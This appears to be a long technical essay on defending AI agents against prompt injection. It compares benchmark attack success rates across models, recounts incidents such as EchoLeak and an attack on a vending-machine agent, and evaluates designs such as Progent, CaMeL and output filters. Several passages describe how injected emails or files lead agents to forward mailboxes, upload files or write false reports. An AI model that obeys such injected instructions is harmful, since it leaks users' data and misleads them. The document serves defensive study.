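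Anthropic says that the two parts of auto mode "fail independently" because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. This makes independence more plausible but doesn't establish it. Testing it would require the attack success rates with only the probes and with only the action classifier, and the card gives neither for the browser. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, by the earlier rule of thumb.

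The results confirm that weakness is concentrated in particular cases. Without probes, Opus 5 followed about 15 of 2,800 injections in the computer-use test, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the successes had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. This concentration helps developers, because one badly exposed workflow is easier to find and redesign than many that are each slightly exposed.

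A layer's value also depends heavily on its quality. On a separate page about browser agents, Anthropic reports that an attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded with 8.0% of the injections that Opus 4.5 encountered. Its older safeguards reduced this rate only to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

OpenAI's recent figures come from its own tests. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect injection in 35 succeeded. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports scores above 97% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on several indirect benchmarks. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.9% of single attempts but was breached within 15 attempts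 20% of the time, so a model that scores about 97% can still be at considerable risk from repeated attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of direct injections from GPT-Red, but its training had included GPT-Red's attacks.

There is little comparable evidence on Google's newer models. Anthropic tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but warns that its result isn't comparable, because competitors had attacked that model while writing the benchmark's attacks. The security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with the guardrail described earlier, claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. A security company has an interest in finding weaknesses, but this benchmark uses deterministic checks to decide which attacks worked.

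### What has happened to shipped agents

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Cross, it let an indirect injection extract data without any action by the user. Warnings and approval requests can't stop an attack that requires no decision from the user. Microsoft's layers against injection include hardened system prompts, spotlighting and its Prompt Shields classifier, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

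In a similar case at Anthropic, an outside party reported that a malicious file in a user's workspace could make Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, upload the user's other files to an attacker's account. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, August 2026) describes an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims that it beats auto mode in Claude Code 80% of the time. Neither product is the one tested in the browser column, so these reports don't contradict the zero there, but they do show how little can be inferred from it about other settings.

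OpenAI tried GPT-Red on a working agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: lowering the price of one item, listing an expensive one far too cheaply and cancelling another customer's order. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI reported the flaws and new safeguards are in testing.

These cases don't show how often real attacks happen. Researchers found most of them and had good reason to publish, whereas a successful thief keeps quiet and may leave no obvious trace.

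### Logging and reviewing alarms

An agent makes the same tool call whether it forwards mail for its user or because of an injected instruction. Anthropic points out that the log of such an attack therefore shows only a successful, authorised call. It gives this as its reason for inspecting tool results live, even though inspection adds delay and misses some attacks.

A log that records only calls is therefore of little use here. For each step it should also hold:

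- the text the agent read and where it came from
- the score or verdict from every layer, including layers that raised no alarm
- the action the agent proposed, even if the software blocked it
- the versions of the model, the prompts and the thresholds

With such a record, a developer who gets a better detector can run it over last month's tool results and find injections the old one missed. The record will also contain a lot of private mail, so it needs strict limits on who can read it and how long the company keeps it.

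When most alarms are false, reviewers can't read them all, but they can group near-identical texts and start with the cases where the layers disagreed. If the classifier passed an email and the guardrail blocked the tool call that followed, either the classifier missed an injection or the guardrail raised a false alarm.

Passing the alarms to users works badly. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, but it does mean a real attack would arrive after a long run of correct approvals.

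Investigating an attack can also spread it. When Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt from the credentials exercise to Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so staff added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up. The same problem arises if a language model summarises alarms for reviewers, since every alarm it reads may contain an injection.

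After a confirmed attack, the developer should also check whatever the agent stores between sessions. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in an agent's memory, or in a file it loads at the start, comes back every time the agent runs. Deleting the original email won't remove that copy. Anthropic also expects it to become more common for classifiers to scan this stored text at the start of a session.

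### Retries and delay

As the arithmetic above shows, an attacker's chance of success grows with each attempt, so it helps to limit retries. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, two attempts have a nearly 1% chance. Software can count flagged texts by sender, domain and document, and hold back everything from a source after one or two confirmed attacks. Attackers can get around this by using new addresses or practising on their own accounts, so the limit makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them.

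Anthropic argues that real attackers seldom get as many attempts as its tests allow, because each attempt increases the chance of detection. That is true only if someone is watching for failed attempts. A fine-tuned model that ignores an injection and finishes its task raises no alarm, so the attacker can keep trying. A classifier that flags these attempts is therefore worth running alongside the model, even if it blocks nothing.

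When layers run one after another, their delays add up. If an agent reads 30 tool results, a classifier that takes 0.1 seconds per result adds 3 seconds to the task, while a guardrail model that takes 2 seconds per result adds a minute. Calling the guardrail only when the classifier flags something saves time, but this is the "flag only if both flag" rule from the first table, which cuts false alarms and misses at least as many attacks as the classifier does alone. To catch more attacks, it's better to choose when to run the guardrail by what the agent is about to do. It could check every call that sends, pays or deletes, and skip calls that only read.

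### Retraining and re-testing

Developers can train models on new attacks found in logs and red-teaming. OpenAI has trained each release since GPT-5.3 on GPT-Red's attacks, and Wallace and colleagues say that its latest models have saturated the common robustness tests. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a finding that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may consist of one attack repeated many times. A developer should therefore remove near-duplicates before training and count distinct kinds of attack instead of texts.

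The whole system needs to be retested whenever the model changes, because robustness doesn't carry over reliably from one version or setting to another. Mythos 5 was about as resistant as Opus 5 in coding and computer use, but without added safeguards it was compromised in 71 browser scenarios, compared with 11 for Opus 5. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, with extended thinking, they succeeded 78.6% of the time after 200 attempts, and 57.1% with safeguards.

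The previous model, Opus 4.5, had an attack success rate of 0% in Anthropic's graphical test with extended thinking. Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks in response, so the later result probably reflects a better attacker as well as a different model. Running the new attacks on Opus 4.5 would separate the two effects.

A model's settings, as well as its version, affect how well it resists attacks. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests in which turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut attack success from 88.3% to 43.5%. Cisco used hostile conversations instead of planted text, so its rates don't apply to injections in email. Its proposed rule for releases is easier to reuse, and would hold a model for further review if its results on the most successful kinds of attack get worse by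 more than three percentage points.

A developer can't apply that rule with a small test. Reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes about 1,000 independent attacked cases for each version. AgentDojo has 629 cases, many of which share a user task or an attacker's goal, so a three-point change could easily be chance.

The tests should also cover any model the system uses as a substitute. Anthropic's safety classifiers can switch a conversation from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. In the coding test without probes, 7.03% of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.56% against Opus 5.

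## Deciding which actions need a control outside the model

The damage an injection can do depends on which actions the agent can take. If the agent in the email example can only write summaries, an injection that gets past every layer produces a bad summary, but if the agent can also send mail, the injection can give a stranger the user's whole mailbox. A developer therefore has to decide for each action whether in-band defences are enough or the action needs a control outside the model.

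### Working through the agent's actions

The decision takes five steps:

1. List every action the agent can take, including showing text to the user. Split a tool into several actions if the risk depends on its arguments, as it does with sending mail.
2. Write down the worst result of each action, assuming that the attacker fully controls the model.
3. Ask whether anyone could undo that result, and would notice in time to do so.
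4. Ask whether untrusted text can influence the action. This includes arguments, such as the recipient, as well as the choice to act at all.
5. Decide whether a measured failure rate is acceptable. If it isn't, the action needs a fixed rule that software enforces whatever the model outputs.

For the email agent, the answers might look like this:

| Action | Worst result | Can the user undo it? | What a stranger's text can influence | Decision |
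|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | A false summary misleads her | Yes, until she acts on it | The whole summary | Accept a measured rate; link to the original email |
| Draft | The draft contains private data or a false claim | Yes, until she sends it | The wording, and the recipient unless software sets it | Accept a measured rate; only she can send drafts |
| Send to a known contact | The wrong colleague gets private mail, or a malicious link arrives in her name | No | The wording and the choice of contact | Fixed rule for recipients and attachments; measured rate for the wording |
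| Send to a new address | The attacker gets her mailbox | No | Everything | Fixed rule: only addresses she typed or approved |

If the mail program adds every sender to the user's contacts, an attacker becomes a known contact by sending one email. A list of people the user has personally written to is safer.

A rough calculation helps with the fifth step:

$$\text{expected loss per year} = N \times a \times p \times c$$

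The expected yearly loss from attacks is $N \times a \times p \times c$, where $N$ is the number of tasks per year, $a$ the share that contain an attack, $p$ the attack success rate and $c$ the loss from one successful attack. With a million tasks a year, one attack per 10,000 tasks and a 2% success rate, two attacks succeed each year on average. A company can tolerate two misleading drafts a year, but perhaps not two leaked mailboxes.

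The value of $p$ should come from adaptive tests, and $a$ is little better than a guess. Attackers will send more injections if the early ones work, and one successful text can reach every user in the same week. For a severe and irreversible action, the developer should also consider the harm from many attacks succeeding at once.

### Checking the tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) puts the fixed rule between the agent and its tools. A policy lists the tool calls the agent may make and the arguments it may use. Ordinary code checks every call against the policy and blocks any that no rule allows. If the user asks for a summary of her newest email, the policy allows reading that email and nothing else, so the forwarding call fails even if the model follows the injected instruction. The agent receives an error message and can still finish the summary.

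Writing a policy by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes it from the user's request before the agent has read any untrusted text. Some tasks need more permissions later. In the developers' example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed her. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the agent needs permission to read that mail and post the summary. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox.

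After a tool result, the policy-writing model may propose a new policy $P'$ to replace the current one, $P$. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, then tests whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

where $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows. If the condition holds, the new policy permits nothing new and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. Posting to Slack needs approval because the first policy didn't allow it. An injection that fools the policy-writing model into adding permission to send mail also triggers a request for approval.

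With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved utility. The 1.0% comes from a setting that approved every expansion of the policy automatically, to simulate a careless user, so it reflects how often the policy-writing model resisted the attacks as well as how well the rules worked. Attack success was 2.5% with only the first policy, and 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates needed approval, though a reviewer in an experiment is probably more careful than a user who has seen hundreds of requests.

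### Tracking where data came from

A rule based on tool names and arguments has no information about where an address came from. If the user asks the agent to send the meeting notes to the address in Bob's latest email, the agent must take the recipient from untrusted text. The rule must then either allow an address that an attacker might have written or block the task.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and others, 2025) tracks where each value came from. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. Here the program would find Bob's email, get an address from it and send the notes there. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the email and extracts the address. The software that runs the program stores the address with a record of its source, and the notes with a record of who may read them. It checks these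 records against a policy before sending anything.

An injection in Bob's email can change the extracted address, but it can't add a step to the program. The policy can then block the notes from being sent to anyone who isn't a permitted reader, or require the user's approval first.

Narisetty and colleagues cite a reported result in which CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, with no successful injections of the kind it is designed to stop. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Later tests suggest that CaMeL can reduce utility much more than this. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective of ten defences overall, but it reduced ordinary utility the most on four of their five models.

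Separating the two models isn't enough without policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with policy checks switched off. With the checks on, the system blocked every attack, but its utility collapsed. Two other attacks succeeded without policy checks because the user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that carried out whatever the file contained, which let the attacker control the tools through the file.

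### How well attackers have tested these systems

Most reported results for Progent, CaMeL and similar systems come from static attacks, which also made in-band defences look strong. Narisetty and colleagues therefore warn that confidence in these systems is premature. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, with the open model Qwen2.5-7B acting as the agent and writing the policies. They wrote the attack by hand, presenting the malicious action as a harmless step that someone had already authorised, in the hope that the policy-writing model would allow it.

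| AgentDojo suite | No defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace suite can't show any benefit, because the undefended agent already ignored every injection in it. Without that suite, the means are about 39%, 6% and 4%. The adaptive attack did worse than the static one overall, which suggests it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think its gentler wording persuaded the agent less often. Under the static attack, Progent cut the share of tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. All four researchers work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this kind of design. They describe the results as preliminary.

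Ma and colleagues' adaptive search provides somewhat stronger evidence. On GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 52.4% of cases with no defence and 7.7% with Progent. When the user left the choice of action to a document, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time against Progent, compared with 54.2% against the PIGuard classifier, because Progent's policies for many of these tasks allowed only reading. But the search made only six attempts per target, and nobody has yet attacked Progent or CaMeL as hard as researchers have attacked in-band defences.

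### One attempt, then twenty-five

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compare in-prompt defences and detectors with rules outside the model. They work at Missan Oil Company, the University of Misan and Iraq's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, and declare no competing interests. Their main results come from a simulation of 13 tasks. The software around the agent is real, but a formula determines whether the model obeys an injection. They also ran the tasks with real Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

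| Defence | Simulated, 1 attempt | Simulated, up to 25 attempts | Qwen 1.5B, 10 attempts | Qwen 7B, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 29% | 100% | 91% | 85% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 16% | 100% | 84% | 60% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 7% | 100% | 38% | 0% |
| Rules fitted to the task | 4% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, in-band defences go from looking excellent against one attempt to looking useless against 25 because the formula assumes that they weaken with every attempt. Results from real models supported that assumption for the warning alone and contradicted it for the detector.

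The real-model results are also limited because the attacks were static and the ten-attempt figures were calculated from single-attempt success rates. With the detector, no attack on the 7B model succeeded in 156 runs, but the true success rate could still be nearly 2% per attempt, or about 18% over ten attempts. An attacker who adapts to the detector would probably succeed more often, as earlier studies of adaptive attacks found.

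The results for the fixed rules also flatter them, because the rules permit exactly the calls that the scoring counts as authorised. Real policies will be less complete. The study includes a more useful test of this, which runs 33 working attack variants directly against rules of different quality:

| Rule | Variants it would allow |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 |
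| Stricter checks on arguments | 6 |
| Permissions fitted to the task | 1 |

Permission to use the sending tool is therefore far too broad for the email agent. The rule has to check every recipient's full address against the permitted addresses.

Human approval was a poor substitute for rules in the simulation. Without rules, an attacker in full control of the model got a severe action past the reviewer in every run by asking repeatedly. Refusing every request after the first cut this to 17.3% of runs. The reviewer was simulated, so these rates may not hold for people, but a cap on approval requests per task is easy to add.

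### Keeping known secrets in

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine configurations of a chatbot whose system prompt contained three secrets. An attacking model made ten attempts per round and rewrote them based on the chatbot's replies. The attacker and the chatbot both used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

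Only the two configurations with an output filter withstood the attacks. The filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. In 15,000 attacks, it let through nothing that the researchers counted as a leak. Every defence that acted only on the input or prompt had a near-total leak, the earliest after 39 rounds and the last after 277.

This is good evidence for checking outputs in code, but the perfect score may overstate the protection. The filter and the scoring both look for exact text, so a paraphrased or encoded secret would get past the filter without counting as a leak. When Deep and colleagues combined all the other defences without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored high enough to have revealed a complete secret. The in-band layers therefore worked better together than their individual results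 suggest.

The attacks also came from the user, so the study doesn't measure injections in tool results. Six of its seven researchers work at Swept AI, which sells testing of this kind and which the paper recommends. The seventh is at the University of Michigan.

An email agent can use the same filter for passwords or access keys, because the filter can search for their exact text. Most private mail can't be reduced to a list of forbidden strings, so a rule about who can receive it protects it better.

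### What the impossibility arguments prove

The case for moving control out of the model usually starts from the shared channel, in which the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured how well models keep the two apart. They took 9,160 text tasks and added a harmless extra request to each, such as asking for the name for a group of crows. A particular word in the output, here "murder", shows that the model answered the request. The separation score is

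$$\frac{\text{cases with the word only when the request is an instruction}}{\text{all cases with the word when the request is an instruction}}$$

Suppose a model answers 800 extra requests when they are placed among its instructions, but only 200 of them when they appear in the data. It ignores the other 600, so its separation score is 600/800, or 75%. None of the models that Zverev and colleagues tested scored high, and prompting and fine-tuning either didn't improve separation much or reduced utility.

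The measurements cover particular models from 2024 and don't rule out better separation. Meta SecAlign did very well on tasks from the same dataset, but adaptive attacks still succeeded against it, so a good score on those tasks doesn't establish a secure boundary.

Several papers attempt proofs. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) has the simplest result. It applies the earlier point, that a classifier must give identical emails the same score, to the whole agent. If an attack gives the agent the same information as a legitimate request, the agent acts on both with the same probability $q$. The attack then succeeds with probability $q$ and the agent wrongly refuses the legitimate request with probability $1-q$, so the two error rates add up to 100%.

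The theorem doesn't show that such a pair exists in every deployment, and it applies equally to a rule outside the model if that rule has no more information than the model. An external control helps here when it adds information that an attacker can't forge in an email, such as a supplier's bank details on file or a confirmation from the user.

Pant and Lohani (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at a model's internal representations. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

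$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Any overlap rules out perfect detection, but at a TV of 0.98 the minimum error is only 1%. An attacker can deliberately write text in the overlap, so this average isn't an attack success rate. Pant and Lohani, who are independent researchers, say explicitly that their result doesn't make all defences equally ineffective.

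Two other results have narrower conditions:

- *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns software that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. It proves that such a wrapper can't remove every unsafe case if it also preserves utility and changes its output only gradually as the prompt changes. A classifier that deletes a flagged email makes an abrupt change, so the theorem probably doesn't cover it.
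- *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that a filter much faster than the model can't catch every harmful prompt. This is relevant to small classifiers, but not to a guardrail as large as the agent. The theorem is also about prompts that are harmful in themselves, which many injections are not.

Together, these arguments make it implausible that in-band defences can guarantee protection against prompt injection, at least with current architectures. But none of them gives a useful lower limit on how often a particular agent will fail.

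### When a low failure rate is enough

Failure rates have fallen substantially, as Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 show. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on 20 attacked banking cases each, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. This is weak evidence, because the test used one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks and zero successes in 20 cases is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 15%.

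In the same test, an external rule that allowed payments only to a strict list of payees cut ordinary utility from 100% to 80% on both models, because it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. A single blocked payment had such a large effect because the test had few tasks. The rule did not reduce attack success in these cases, although it did block some calls that the attacker wanted.

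If the model rarely fails, drafts don't need a rule outside it, since the user still has to read and send each one. For payments and mail to new addresses, a single successful attack may do more harm than years of interruptions. Asking the user to approve a new payee would have avoided most of the lost utility, if such requests are rare enough for her to read them.

### Harms through text alone

Some attacks never need a forbidden tool call. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an email, and an injection in the email makes the agent report that a supplier has changed its bank details. The user then pays the wrong account herself. Progent's scope excludes attacks on text output and attacks that steer the agent towards one of several permitted choices, such as a particular product. CaMeL's scope also excludes misleading summaries. An injection may alter the value that CaMeL's second model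 extracts, which in this task is the summary.

In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests with real models, every attack that got past the task-fitted rules was of this kind. The agent had permission to write a report on pressure readings, and the injection made it write a false one. The rules let through 1.3% of all attacks on the smaller model and 7.7% on the larger one, which followed this injection more often.

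In-band defences matter most here, because the only thing to protect is how the model reads the text. A classifier may remove the injected passage, and a fine-tuned model may summarise the email without obeying the passage. Neither can detect an ordinary lie. An email that falsely announces new bank details contains no instruction to the agent, and an accurate summary will repeat the claim. The agent can show the sender's address and the original sentence beside any claim about money. The payment system can also require the user to confirm new bank details with the supplier by calling a number she already has.
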